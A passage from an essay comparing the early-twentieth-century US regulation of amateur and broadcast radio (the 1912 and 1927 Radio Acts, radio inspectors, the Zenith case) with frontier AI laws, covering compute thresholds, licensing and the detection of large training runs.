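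Boyd Phelps, an amateur in Minneapolis, thought this ridiculous. In January 1922 he tuned a 100-watt transmitter to wavelengths as short as 35 metres, and wrote that the licence left "a vast number of available waves" below 200 metres. But *Transatlantic Tests 4*, a history by the Radio Society of Great Britain, notes that nobody was yet listening at 35 metres.

By then American amateurs had already reached Europe, though not on these very short waves. After a first attempt failed, the league sent a receiver designer, Paul Godley, to Ardrossan in Scotland to listen for American stations transmitting with less than a kilowatt. He used a nine-tube receiver and a 1,300-foot antenna, according to ARRL's *Transatlantic Tests Mark 99th Anniversary* (2020). On 9 December 1921 he heard station 1BCG in Connecticut, and early on 12 December he received a twelve-word message of congratulations from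 it. RSGB's *Transatlantic Tests 2* reports that Godley heard 26 American stations and that British amateurs heard eight at home.

The tests showed that a signal sent with modest power could cross an ocean, but 1BCG used 230 to 235 metres, above the ordinary amateur limit. A year later amateurs on both sides of the ocean heard each other, still at around 200 metres and with high power.

The breakthrough on shorter waves came in November 1923. Leon Deloy, an amateur in Nice, had spent a month visiting American stations and then built a transmitter for 100 metres. On 25 November Fred Schnell of the league heard Deloy clearly in West Hartford, Connecticut. Two nights later Schnell replied on 110 metres and the two exchanged messages, the first two-way amateur contact across the Atlantic. John Reinartz, another Connecticut amateur, joined them on 115 metres. Both Americans used 500-watt transmitters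 of ordinary design. On 8 December Jack Partridge contacted Schnell's station from a small house in London with a short garden.

Between 1912 and early 1923, amateurs could use any wavelength below 200 metres on an ordinary licence, though they barely used most of them. In March 1923 a government conference gave amateurs a band from 150 to 200 metres and, according to *First Band, Top Band*, reserved all shorter wavelengths but left them open to special licensing. Schnell therefore needed permission, which the local radio supervisor gave him in about a day. Reinartz used a station with an experimental licence. The amateurs made their most famous discovery under these exceptions, eight months after losing free use of the wavelengths involved.

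Others were also exploring these waves. Marconi had tested a 97-metre wave from Cornwall to his yacht that spring, and the Pittsburgh broadcaster KDKA was using 103 metres, which spoiled one of Reinartz's contacts with Deloy. But the amateurs showed that private individuals could explore these waves with ordinary equipment.

Nobody yet knew why short waves travelled so far. In 1924 the Harvard engineer Arthur Kennelly repeated the standard view that land and sea absorb short waves more readily than long ones, but admitted that 100-metre waves crossed oceans at night on very little power. He suspected, correctly, that a conducting layer high in the atmosphere was responsible. This layer, now called the ionosphere, bends the waves back to earth far beyond the reach of waves that travel along the ground.

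Once the short waves proved valuable, many others wanted them. According to *Six Segments Sans Spark*, a history of the changes made in 1924, the Department opened bands near 80, 40, 20 and 5 metres to amateurs that July, and in exchange they gave up all access above 200 metres. In October a conference divided the entire range among broadcasters, public services, aircraft and others. By the same history's figures, amateurs kept a little over a quarter of the frequencies between 200 and 18.7 metres and had to share some of these with the army. A treaty signed in Washington in 1927 left them about a tenth of the same range. Six months before the new limits applied, according to *Family Harmonics*, regulators were already issuing permits for commercial stations on the frequencies that amateurs were about to lose.

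The notice announcing the 1924 bands, which Radio Digest (1924) printed, had warned amateurs that the bands were tentative and that the Secretary could change them whenever necessary.

### Amateur licensing today

The United States has licensed amateurs since the Radio Act of 1912, apart from shutdowns during the two world wars. The first shutdown began in 1917. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) now issues the licences under Part 97 of its rules, and more than 700,000 people hold one. A single licence covers both the operator and the station.

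New applicants can earn three classes of licence. The Technician test requires 26 correct answers out of 35 multiple-choice questions. The General test has the same length and pass mark, and the Amateur Extra test requires 37 correct answers out of 50. Each higher class gives access to more frequencies. The FCC dropped its last Morse requirement in February 2007.

At least three volunteer examiners, rather than FCC staff, conduct each examination session. They are licensed amateurs and work under organisations that the FCC accredits. These organisations also write the questions and publish the full pool in advance. An examiner cannot test a close relative.

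Amateurs must use the least power they need and never more than 1,500 watts at the output, with lower limits in some bands and for some licence classes. They can build most transmitters without submitting the design for approval, while manufacturers selling radios to the public generally need approval. But amateurs cannot transmit for pay, apart from narrow exceptions such as teaching. Regulators have essentially kept the bargain of 1912, under which people who show some knowledge and accept limits on power, frequency and purpose can experiment with very little supervision.

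### Lighter duties for small AI developers

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois place no duties on a small developer that trains a model with fewer than 10^26 operations, whatever the model's type or purpose. An amateur had to register and stay below one kilowatt, whereas a small AI developer does not have to register and can pass the threshold whenever it can afford to, though duties then begin. The AI laws therefore restrict newcomers less, but they give officials no record of who the newcomers are.

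Congress defined the amateur tier by purpose as well as power, so the Marconi company could not have joined it by reducing its transmitting power. The three state laws use compute thresholds that apply regardless of purpose. A large company that has never used more than 10^26 operations on a model is outside all three laws, however capable its models are and however high its revenue.

Regulation 16, in which Congress halved the power limit near naval stations because the same signal did more harm there, has a better counterpart in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general figure, because a much smaller model might help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The order is no longer in force, but separate thresholds would also work in a state law. A single threshold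 for all models would be either too high for biological models or too low for the rest.

New York's exclusion for universities doing academic research goes further than anything in the Radio Act. It spares universities expense, and few could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations at present. But a university's model can be as dangerous as a company's, and it might be easier to steal because campus computing clusters might be less secure. The European AI Act, as adopted, exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. This exemption depends on what the developer is doing, but it still leaves officials without a record of the exempt models.

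The experimental radio licence suggests a more careful research exemption. A university could train a model above the threshold without most of the usual duties if it first told the regulator what it wanted to learn, how long the work would take and how it would contain the model. Researchers who study a model on isolated computers, without releasing it or giving it internet access, are like radio experimenters using an artificial antenna, and could reasonably get easier terms than a laboratory that plans to publish the model.

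Warnings before fines would also suit small developers, at least for some mistakes. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, gives companies sixty days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. This makes sense for a late report or an incomplete document, but much less for the release of a dangerous model, because the developer cannot undo harm the model has already caused. The Radio Act made a similar distinction, requiring warnings for badly adjusted transmitters, which operators could retune, but not for malicious interference.

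### An examined person in charge of a training run

None of the three state laws requires an examined person to take charge of training a model. Section 3 of the Radio Act was simpler to apply because a radio operator sat at the key and could stop transmitting in a second. Hundreds of people may work on a large training run over several months, and much of the harm legislators fear would come later, when other people use the model. The examined person would therefore need the authority to stop the run and to withhold the finished model, and would probably be a senior manager.

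Deciding what the exam should test is harder. Many amateurs caused interference through ignorance, and those who learned to tune a transmitter and listen before sending caused much less. The Department treated interference from test transmissions as wilful if the operator had neither listened first nor repeated the station's call signal. AI developers have no comparable body of knowledge for making a powerful model safe. The best experts are still surprised by what their models can do. Most of them already work for the companies that an exam would be meant to restrain, so a hard technical exam would mainly keep out newcomers.

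Skill was not always enough in radio either. Jack Phillips was an expert operator, but he cut off the *Californian*'s ice warning because he was busy with passengers' telegrams. In January 1916 the Secretary suspended the licences of John Bradley, a San Francisco amateur who had used false call signals and interfered with a Marconi station. Licensing had not prevented Bradley's misconduct, but it gave the Secretary a way to penalise him.

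The Morse test of five words per minute is a better model than the written exam for professionals. It checked only whether an amateur could understand an order to stop, not how good they were at radio. An AI exam could likewise test a few duties that do not depend on solving AI safety. An examiner could show candidates a set of worrying test results and ask whether their company's published plan allowed training to continue, or stage the theft of a model and see whether they cut off access, preserved the evidence and reported the theft to New York within 72 hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission examines reactor operators in a similar way, with a written exam and an operating test that includes a simulator, and each licence is valid only for a particular facility.

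Such a licence would do most good if it belonged to the person and not the company. An employee who could lose it would have a reason to refuse an unlawful instruction, and could point to the law when a manager objected. But a company might choose someone junior to take the blame. Congress guarded against this in 1912 by making the owner's penalty four times the operator's for the same breach. An AI law would need a far larger ratio, because a fine big enough to deter a company worth billions would be more than any employee could pay.

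Amateur radio's system of volunteer examiners would be hard to copy for AI. Amateur radio has hundreds of thousands of licensees with no money at stake, so it is easy to find three examiners who do not know the candidate. Few people have run a very large training project, and almost all of them work for the candidate's employer or one of its rivals. A government examiner with less technical knowledge but no shares in these companies would be preferable. Publishing the questions in advance would do little harm to a written test of the law, but would make a simulated emergency useless as a test.

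### If the exempt tier becomes the valuable one

In 1912 Congress restricted amateurs to short waves, where it thought they could do little harm or good. The short waves proved valuable because of a layer of the atmosphere that few people understood at the time. Legislators who exempt small AI models are making a similar assumption, but its failure would be easier to foresee, because AI developers already know that better methods steadily reduce the compute a given capability needs. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may in time do what only a model trained with far more can do now.

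If the low tier turned out to be merely valuable, the best policy would be to leave it alone. Phelps could try 35 metres without anyone's approval, and Schnell got approval for 110 metres in only a day. If either had faced a long application, the discovery might have come later or from a company that kept it secret. This is a strong argument against imposing a full set of duties on small developers as a precaution.

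Greater capability in AI brings danger as well as value. Short waves, by contrast, let amateurs send messages farther but gave them no new way to hurt people who had no radios. A small model that could design better drugs might also help design a poison, so a regulator would have to change the licensing threshold to cover such models. Small developers would resent this as much as the amateurs resented losing their frequencies.

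When the Department changed the bands open to amateurs, it already had their names. Writing to each one was too much work, so it announced the new bands in the league's magazine and required amateurs to return their old licences before using them. An American state that lowered its compute threshold would not know which developers to notify. A free, one-page registration for developers well below the threshold, perhaps starting at 10^25 operations, would largely solve this without requiring safety plans or audits. It would take a small company about an hour and should include universities.

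Registration would not solve the problem of models already released. The Department could make amateurs leave a wavelength because they still had their transmitters and the order applied to messages they had not yet sent. Once a small developer has published a model's weights, the adjustable values that training produces, anyone can copy them. Lowering the threshold afterwards would apply to that developer's next model but could not recall the copies.

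## Finding unlicensed transmitters and unlicensed training runs

A register lists only the people who have come forward. To find the rest, the Department of Commerce had about a dozen radio inspectors and some help from customs officers. Unlicensed transmitters were fairly easy to locate once somebody went looking, because inspectors could pick up their signals. Officials searching for an unregistered training run would have far fewer places to look, but the run would not broadcast a signal they could detect.

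### Inspectors and customs officers

Customs collectors were in charge of enforcement, which suited a law written mainly for ships because customs officers dealt with ships every day. The Department divided the country into nine large districts, each with a principal office at a port's customhouse. San Francisco's district took in California, Nevada, Utah, Arizona and Hawaii, while Chicago's covered all or part of thirteen states.

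Eugene Chamberlain, the Commissioner of Navigation, ran the radio service. His *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Navigation* (Chamberlain, 1912) describes a hurried start. Congress voted the money on 26 August, candidates sat a civil-service examination on 25 September, and the new inspectors were due at their posts by 18 November, less than four weeks before the Act took effect. Their special measuring instruments would not arrive until January. The year's budget of $37,880 also had to cover enforcement of the Wireless Ship Act. Three inspectors had already been enforcing that law, and in the year to June 1912 they made 2,207 inspections at about $3.15 each.

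By mid-1915 there were twelve inspectors, according to Marine Review (1916), a shipping magazine that summarised the Commissioner's later report. They carried out 6,155 ship inspections that year, about ten a week for each inspector, but inspected only 560 stations on land. They also examined 3,194 people who wanted to be operators.

The Department put ships first, with good reason. Chamberlain reports that some steamers were about to leave port with apparatus that did not work at all when an inspector warned the master. Operators often asked inspectors to show them how to readjust their sets. An inspector could certify a passenger steamer's equipment only within two hours of sailing, so that faults had little time to develop before it left. Inspectors could not hold a ship with defective equipment in port, but its master risked a fine of up to $5,000 if it sailed.

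The Act gave no one a right to enter a station, but the Department of Commerce wrote one into its licence forms for ships and public coast stations. Authorised officers could enter "at all reasonable times" and inspect the apparatus, its operation and its operators, and the owner could not alter the listed equipment without approval. These terms worked well for licensed stations, but people who had never applied for a licence had not agreed to them, so an inspector presumably needed their consent or a warrant to enter.

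Penalties also depended on whether the offender had a licence. For breaking a regulation, a licensed station's owner faced a $100 penalty and its operator a $25 one. The Secretary could reduce or cancel these penalties, though both people could lose their licences for repeated violations. Only a court could impose the $500 fine for having no licence, or order the owner to forfeit the apparatus. The Department could therefore discipline a licensed amateur by letter, but needed a federal prosecutor to pursue an unlicensed one.

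### Amateurs who never applied

The usual figures for June 1914, more than 5,000 licensed amateurs and perhaps twice as many transmitters, are not very reliable. To reach 5,000, the number of licensed amateurs would have had to grow by about 3,000 in six months, but Marine Review reports only 2,309 new licences for stations of every kind in the year to June 1914. At least one of these figures must be wrong. Nobody could count the unlicensed stations.

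Whatever the true total, the inspectors could not visit so many people. At the 1915 rate of 560 land stations a year, they would have needed almost eighteen years to see 10,000 transmitters once. The Department therefore gave "provisional" licences to amateurs who lived far from an inspector's office. If an inspector eventually came and found the station in order, he or she crossed out the word "provisional" and signed the licence.

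A visit could uncover many violations. Los Angeles belonged to the San Francisco district, and in late 1915 the Bureau of Navigation's radio engineer went there with an assistant inspector. They caught the eight amateurs mentioned earlier for using wavelengths above 200 metres. They also reported six others for transmitting without proper licences, and the Department of Commerce referred those cases to the United States attorney. One of the six, Richard White of Pasadena, was also using improper call letters.

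A year earlier a federal court had fined another Los Angeles amateur, A. W. Eaton, for having no licence. Eaton argued that he did not need one because his signals could not leave California or interfere with the commercial stations nearby. The court convicted him because he could still spoil other amateurs' reception of signals from outside the state. The Department called this a precedent. The ruling made the exemption for local stations very narrow, since almost any transmitter in a city had a licensed amateur within range.

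Most unlicensed amateurs were probably never caught, because they disturbed nobody who would complain. This left the register badly incomplete, but that was tolerable because Congress wanted to prevent interference, and a station that nobody noticed caused little of it.

### Why a transmitter is easy to find

A transmitter is useless unless somebody can receive its signal, and an inspector can receive it as well as anyone else. To locate the transmitter, the inspector uses a loop of wire, which picks up signals strongly from some directions and hardly at all from others. The inspector turns the loop until the signal fades and draws a line on a map along the direction this gives. A second reading from another place gives a second line, and the transmitter is where the two cross. An error of one degree at ten kilometres puts the crossing about 175 metres out, so the inspector moves closer and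 repeats the readings.

Neighbours can save the inspector much of this work by complaining. *Shake Hands With the "R. I."* (Pyle, 1924) describes the many letters inspectors received once the public began buying receivers. Pyle, who had spent a year as an inspector in Detroit and clearly sympathised with his former colleagues, shows how unreliable these complaints were. Listeners blamed the amateur down the street, whom they could picture, when the noise was often coming from a ship hundreds of miles away. Pyle opens with a letter, probably invented, from a man who insists that ships cannot be the cause because his town is twenty miles from the ocean.

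To find out who was actually responsible, inspectors listened for four or five hours a night, often on receivers they had bought themselves. By then, about 20,000 amateurs were transmitting. Inspectors learned of problems from complaints and could use the signal to find its source, but this required travel, and they had so little money for it that they let complaints from a district pile up before making the trip.

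### Pirate radio and open AI models

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, drew on this experience to argue against relying on licences for AI. His Brookings article *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) describes how the FCC sends out vehicles with direction-finding equipment to look for unlicensed "pirate" stations. One station the agency closed while he was chair consisted of an ordinary laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter, hidden in the attic of a Brooklyn tenement.

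Wheeler expects "pirate AI" because, as with pirate radio, the equipment is cheap and easy to get. Anyone can download an openly available model and modify it. A licence that applied only to the largest developers would do nothing about these users, some of whom would use the models to cause harm.

This is a fair objection to relying on developer licences alone, but the comparison makes pirate AI sound easier to police than it would be. The FCC could find the Brooklyn station because it was broadcasting. A laptop running a model in the same attic would emit no signal that an inspector could use to tell what it was doing, and it would cause no interference for neighbours to report.

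The comparison also has little to do with training a frontier model. Even a laptop that performed 10^14 operations a second would need more than 30,000 years to reach the 10^26 operations at which the American state laws apply. A developer needs thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and enough electricity for a small town, all of which leave evidence.

### What officials can observe of a training run

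Two reviews assess this evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI chips and rates how close each is to working. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a computing site can be before officials can no longer find it. The table uses Ansari's ratings, in which "near-term" means a method needs engineering but no fundamental research.

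| Source of evidence | What it shows | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and trade records | Who bought the chips | Trade data usable now; a full chip registry is near-term |
| Electricity use | Where the large sites are | Usable now as a rough guide; telling AI from other heavy users is near-term |
| Cloud customer records | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | Billing data usable now; systematic identity checks are near-term |
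| Developers' own reports | How much compute a developer says it used | In use |
| On-site inspection | What equipment is there, and what its records contain | Usable now |
| Checks built into chips | How much computing the chips have done, or which training run they carried out | Needs research |

Chip sales are a good place to start because few companies make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, working largely from public information, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

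The chips' owner may be known even when their location is not. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only about 15 per cent of them, although it looked only for very large sites. A chip could help to confirm its own location by answering a coded message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari rates this method as near-term and cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

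Buildings are the nearest equivalent to a radio signal, because officials can see them without the owner's help. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs a row of cooling towers or a large chilling plant. Satellite images show this equipment, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with a tenth of that computing power can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with a hundredth fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that officials could find most sites of about 10,000 H100s or more, provided nobody had tried to hide them. They admit that this figure rests on a single analysis, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones.

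A limit of 10,000 chips suits the American threshold of 10^26 operations quite well. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its maximum, 10,000 of them take about nine and a half months to reach the threshold. Few developers would want to wait much longer, so most runs of this size should take place at sites that a satellite can pick out. Satellites would be a less reliable way to enforce the European threshold, which is only 10^25 operations. The limit will also suit the American threshold less well over time, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity.

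Electricity records may not distinguish a data centre from a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine, because all of them draw a steady load day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines. Ansari found no published study of how often officials would mistake one of these sites for a training run. Until someone measures this, an unusual electricity bill is a reason to ask questions but should not be enough for a penalty.

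Cloud companies know much more about their customers because, for billing, they already record which chips each customer rents, for how long and how the chips are connected. On the same assumption about speed, 10^26 operations would take around 70 million hours of H100 time, and no cloud company could overlook a bill that size. Ansari describes a proposal for companies to add up each customer's hours and raise a warning as the total nears the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power draw and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests. But each company sees only its own customers, and developers that own their chips do not appear in cloud records.

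Ansari found in April 2026 that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none had set up an independent technical way to check them. Radio inspectors, by contrast, could check an owner's claims by putting a wavemeter beside the transmitter.

Officials could use existing methods to check roughly whether a developer's cloud bills match the computation its model needs. The model described earlier, which needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, should take about 25 million H100 hours to train. If the developer's bills showed 100 million hours, it should have to explain the difference, which might come from inefficient use of its chips or from other experiments. This check would catch only large errors, so it would be most useful for developers well away from a threshold.

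More precise checks would have to come from the chips. H100s already have counters that record how many operations they perform, but Nvidia designed these for finding faults, and regulators could not rely on them if an owner had a reason to alter the count. Alternatively, a developer could save copies of the model at intervals during training, and an inspector could repeat a short stretch of the work from one copy to see whether the result matched the next. Ansari rates both secure counters and this kind of proof as needing research, and cites an estimate that built-in checks would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip companies began at the end of 2026, officials could expect to rely on them between 2032 and 2034.

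A sufficiently determined developer could evade any one of these checks, so officials would need several that do not depend on one another. Ansari suggests that a chip would not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering left marks that an inspector could find later. International nuclear inspectors apply the same principle when they put seals on equipment.

On-site inspection needs no new technology, and the number of places to visit is manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. That estimate is probably too low, and companies have built many more since, but twelve radio inspectors carried out over 6,000 ship inspections in a year. Each data centre would take much longer to inspect than a ship, however. A radio inspector could switch on a ship's transmitter and measure the wave, but a data centre inspector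 has to learn from records what rows of similar machines have been computing. That work requires somebody who could earn far more working for the developer. Inspectors also cannot be there all the time, so they can learn little about what ran between visits unless the owner has kept the logs.

An AI law could copy the right of entry in the 1912 licence forms by making consent to inspection a condition of registration. The same condition should apply to data-centre owners as well as developers. An unregistered developer, like an amateur who never applied for a radio licence, has not consented to inspection, but it may well be renting its chips from a company that has.

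## Why the 1912 Act failed when broadcasting began

Congress wrote the 1912 Act for telegraph operators on ships and along the coast, and radio inspectors could enforce only the rules it contained. In 1922 hundreds of stations began broadcasting speech and music. The Department of Commerce needed to give each station its own wavelength, limit its hours and sometimes refuse licenses to new stations, but the Act said almost nothing about this. The Department managed for four years, largely because most stations cooperated. In December 1925 a Chicago company stopped cooperating, and by the following July the Department had lost control over wavelengths, hours and power.

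### Telegraph rules for broadcasters

A telegraph station sends a message to a particular receiver and then stops, so several stations can take turns on one wavelength, as ships did on 600 metres. A broadcaster sends for hours at a time to people who cannot ask for a repeat. If two broadcasters interfere, listeners may lose both programmes.

The Act's technical rules did not deal with this problem. The first regulation required each station to designate a normal wavelength, either no longer than 600 metres or longer than 1,600 metres, and the second let most stations use other wavelengths within the same limits. The only regulation on sharing time applied near naval and military stations, where private stations that interfered could not transmit during the first fifteen minutes of each hour. Because these rules were part of the statute, only Congress could rewrite them, and the Secretary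 of Commerce could waive a rule but not add one.

KDKA in Pittsburgh began regular broadcasts on 2 November 1920 with the results of the presidential election. From December 1921 the Department of Commerce put broadcasters on just two wavelengths, 360 metres for entertainment and 485 metres for market news and weather reports. This arrangement could not last because the number of stations grew too quickly. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990) reports 28 stations at the end of 1921 and 576 a year later.

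The Department did not have a licence form suitable for broadcasting. In 1925 it licensed a broadcasting station owned by Zenith, a radio manufacturer, and a court reprinted the licence in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926). The form allowed Zenith to exchange messages with ships, at rates that the Secretary had approved.

### The first radio conference and the Intercity case

Secretary of Commerce Herbert Hoover called a conference on radio telephony in February 1922. Its members were mostly engineers and officials, with one congressman and the president of the amateurs' league. They asked Congress to give the Secretary "adequate legal authority" over the building and operation of most stations (Department of Commerce, 1922). They proposed a band from 285 to 485 metres for private broadcasters, enough for about forty channels at the ten-kilohertz spacing the Department later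 used. They also recommended that the Secretary stop issuing broadcasting licences in a region once all its frequencies were taken.

Hoover made the same case to the public in *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation*, an article for *Radio Broadcast* magazine. He called the situation "simply intolerable" and wrote that his Department had no adequate solution of its own.

By then Hoover was already in court for refusing a licence to Intercity Radio, a telegraph company that had sent messages between New York and other cities since January 1920. When the company's last licence expired in November 1921, Hoover refused a new one because he could not find a wavelength it could use without interfering with government or private stations. Intercity went to court, which ordered him to issue the licence.

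The D.C. Circuit upheld the order on 5 February 1923. Hoover had argued that the Act left the whole matter to his discretion, but the judges held that his discretion covered only the choice of wavelength. The Act required every licence to state a wavelength, and he could choose the one that would cause the least interference, but he could not refuse a licence on the ground that every wavelength would cause some interference. The judges pointed out that Congress had known about interference in 1912 and had tried to minimise it rather than prevent it. They also relied on the Attorney General's opinion of 1912.

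The Secretary therefore had to license every qualified applicant, as United Wireless had feared in 1910, but could still choose the wavelength on which a new station would cause the least interference.

### Order without legal authority

For the next three years Hoover kept more control than the ruling allowed. According to Hazlett, Hoover still chose stations' wavelengths and hours, and declined to process some new applications. The Department also gave broadcasters more spectrum. By late 1924 their band ran from 550 to 1,500 kHz, enough for 96 channels spaced 10 kHz apart, six of which the United States left to Canada.

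Hoover held a conference every year and treated its recommendations as a substitute for a law he did not have. This worked because a station that kept to its assignment could expect neighbouring stations to do the same. About 500 people attended the last conference, in November 1925, where Hoover congratulated the industry on "a large measure of self-government" (Department of Commerce, *Proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference*, 1926).

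He then told them that there was no room left. The country had 578 stations on 89 wavelengths, every channel had at least one station, and more than 175 applications were waiting. The number of stations equipped to use at least 500 watts had also risen from 115 to 197 in a year, and their combined power had grown three and a half times. Stations in distant cities could share a wavelength only if neither reached too far, so each increase in power made sharing harder.

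Hoover considered two ways to fit more stations in and rejected both. Dividing the broadcasting hours among more stations would ruin the better ones, which could cost $100,000 a year to run whether they broadcast one day a week or seven. Widening the band would take frequencies from the amateurs, and most receivers could not tune to those frequencies. He concluded that someone would have to decide who could broadcast, and that the choice should depend on benefit to the public. He wanted the federal government to control wavelengths and power, and each community to have a large say in who used the wavelengths assigned to it.

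The National Association of Broadcasters also wanted a test of public need, but asked that "due consideration should be given to existing stations". Hoover warned against keeping the present users in place permanently. Both proposals needed a new law. The conference's legislation committee included an E. F. McDonald, almost certainly the Zenith executive whom the government prosecuted a few months later.

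### The Zenith case

Zenith's licence for its station at Mount Prospect, outside Chicago, allowed it to broadcast only two hours a week, from ten to midnight on Thursdays, on 332.4 metres. General Electric's Denver station could claim even those hours. In December 1925, Zenith began broadcasting at other times on 329.5 metres, one of the six wavelengths reserved for Canada.

The government charged Zenith and McDonald under section 1 of the Act, which made it a crime to transmit except "under and in accordance with a license". Zenith admitted the facts. Judge James Wilkerson nevertheless found for the defendants on 16 April 1926, for three connected reasons.

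Wilkerson began with Section 2 of the Act, which required a licence to state the hours "for which the station is licensed for work". These words seem to support the government, but he read them together with the regulations, where the only rule about dividing time concerned naval and military stations. Congress had given the Secretary no power to add rules of his own. The Act was at the least ambiguous, and a court should not stretch an ambiguous law to create a crime.

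Wilkerson also doubted that the government's reading was constitutional. Congress may let an official apply a law, but it must give the official a standard to follow. Wilkerson could find no rule in the Act for how Hoover should divide the week's airtime between Zenith and General Electric.

Finally, the judge assumed for the sake of argument that Zenith had broken the fifteenth regulation, which limited most noncommercial stations to wavelengths of 200 metres or less unless their licences allowed longer ones. Even so, because Congress had set a specific penalty of $100 for breaking a regulation, prosecutors could not use the broader section 1 to seek a $500 fine and the forfeiture of the transmitter for the same act.

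The ruling was narrower than later accounts suggest. Hazlett writes that the court explicitly denied the Department discretion over times and wavelengths. Wilkerson did deny that the Secretary could make new regulations, and his reasoning about hours was damaging. But he did not hold that a station could use any wavelength it liked, and he left several questions undecided. The Department could still have tried to collect $100 from a station that broke a regulation, though a successful broadcaster could easily afford that.

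### The July 1926 opinion and the scramble for wavelengths

One court had now ruled that Hoover could choose a station's wavelength, and another that he could make no rules beyond those in the Act. The journal of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers reported in *A request for decision on radio law* (1926) that these confusing decisions and Congress's failure to finish a new law had led the Department to ask the Attorney General how much authority it had.

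William Donovan, the acting Attorney General, replied on 8 July that the Secretary could not assign channels, fix hours, limit power or issue licences for a limited time, according to the summary in Wilkerson's later ruling, *United States v. American Bond & Mortgage Co* (1929). Donovan considered the Act a "direct legislative regulation of the use of wave lengths" (quoted in *the law as it affects broadcasting*, 2026), which meant that Congress had already done the regulating. This reading fits the first regulation, which required stations to designate their own wavelengths, but it is harder to reconcile with section 2, which required each licence to state the wavelengths "authorized" to prevent interference.

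The Secretary still had to license everyone who qualified. Stations soon began moving to better wavelengths, including ones that others were already using. They also moved into the gaps between channels. When a receiver picks up two stations on slightly different frequencies, it produces a whistle at the difference between the two frequencies. Stations on 1,000 and 1,010 kHz produce a 10 kHz whistle, which is too high to bother most listeners. A third station on 1,005 kHz adds a 5 kHz whistle to both, spoiling their reception as well as its own.

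The Federal Radio Commission (1927), which Congress created to deal with the interference, found 732 stations on the air in March 1927. Of these, 129 were using frequencies between the regular channels, and 41 were on or overlapping the Canadian ones. Stations in the same city needed to be 50 kHz apart, but some were within 10 kHz or even 2 kHz of each other. Some older stations had also raised their power five to ten times. Orestes Caldwell, one of the commissioners, compared a receiver of that winter to "a peanut roaster with assorted whistles".

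Caldwell also said that 250 new stations had appeared. The total had grown by only 154 since the November 1925 conference, so if he was right, about a hundred older stations must have closed. He was defending the commission's work, so he had reason to make the earlier disorder sound dramatic. But the commission had to move the 129 stations individually, so that figure is more reliable than his descriptions.

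Some cities acted before Congress did. In early 1927, Minneapolis ordered broadcasters to move their towers outside the city, forbade local stations to transmit at the same time, and gave itself the power to cut off the electricity of any station that disobeyed (Kirkpatrick, 2011, *Regulation Before Regulation*). But cities had no power over stations in other states.

### What Congress changed in 1927

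Congress first tried to stop stations from claiming their new wavelengths as property. On 8 December 1926 it passed a joint resolution that limited the length of licences and made applicants give up any claim to a wavelength or to the "ether", the medium people then thought carried radio waves. Without the resolution, a station that had grabbed a good wavelength in August could have argued that a later law was taking its property.

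The *United States Radio Act of 1927* replaced the 1912 Act on 23 February. It created the Federal Radio Commission, with five members, each from a different region. No more than three could belong to the same party, and none could have a financial interest in making or selling radio equipment or in operating stations. The commission could assign each station's frequency, power, hours and location. It could also make any lawful regulations it considered necessary to prevent interference.

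Congress replaced the 1912 Act's nineteen detailed regulations with a test of whether a licence would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The commission was to grant a licence that met this test and hold a hearing before refusing one. A broadcasting licence could last no more than three years and gave its holder no right to the frequency after it expired. Applicants again had to waive any claim based on earlier use.

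The new powers produced results quickly. The commission first met on 15 March and issued temporary permits on 24 April. Six days later, its chairman reported that the Canadian wavelengths were clear and that all 129 stations broadcasting between channels had moved. The commission then gave nearly every station a new assignment from 15 June, under sixty-day licences so that it could correct mistakes. After its first hearing, it refused a request to move a Zenith-built station at Mount Prospect from 1,140 to 770 kHz.

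Better rules did not create more room, however. The commission admitted that it could not end interference without closing at least 400 stations.

In the *American Bond* case two years later, Wilkerson held that Congress had now supplied the standard he had found missing in 1926. "Public interest, convenience, or necessity" was a vague phrase, but Congress had borrowed it from public utility law, and the rest of the Act required the commission to prevent interference and to spread good service fairly across the country.

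### The dispute over why Congress acted

The standard account, given by the Federal Judicial Center, is that the rulings of 1926 led to chaos and Congress restored order. The Supreme Court went further in 1969, stating that before 1927 "the allocation of frequencies was left entirely to the private sector". This is wrong, since the Department of Commerce had been allocating frequencies for years. Caldwell described the period before July 1926 as "five years of orderly development".

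Hazlett thinks the legislators who passed the 1927 Act understood that private rights in frequencies could prevent interference. Economists since Ronald Coase had mostly treated the Act as a mistake by legislators who did not realise this. In Hazlett's view, the Commerce Department had been running something close to a system of first-come rights, and Hoover let it collapse to force Congress to pass the law he wanted. Congress then acted when the courts were beginning to rebuild that system.

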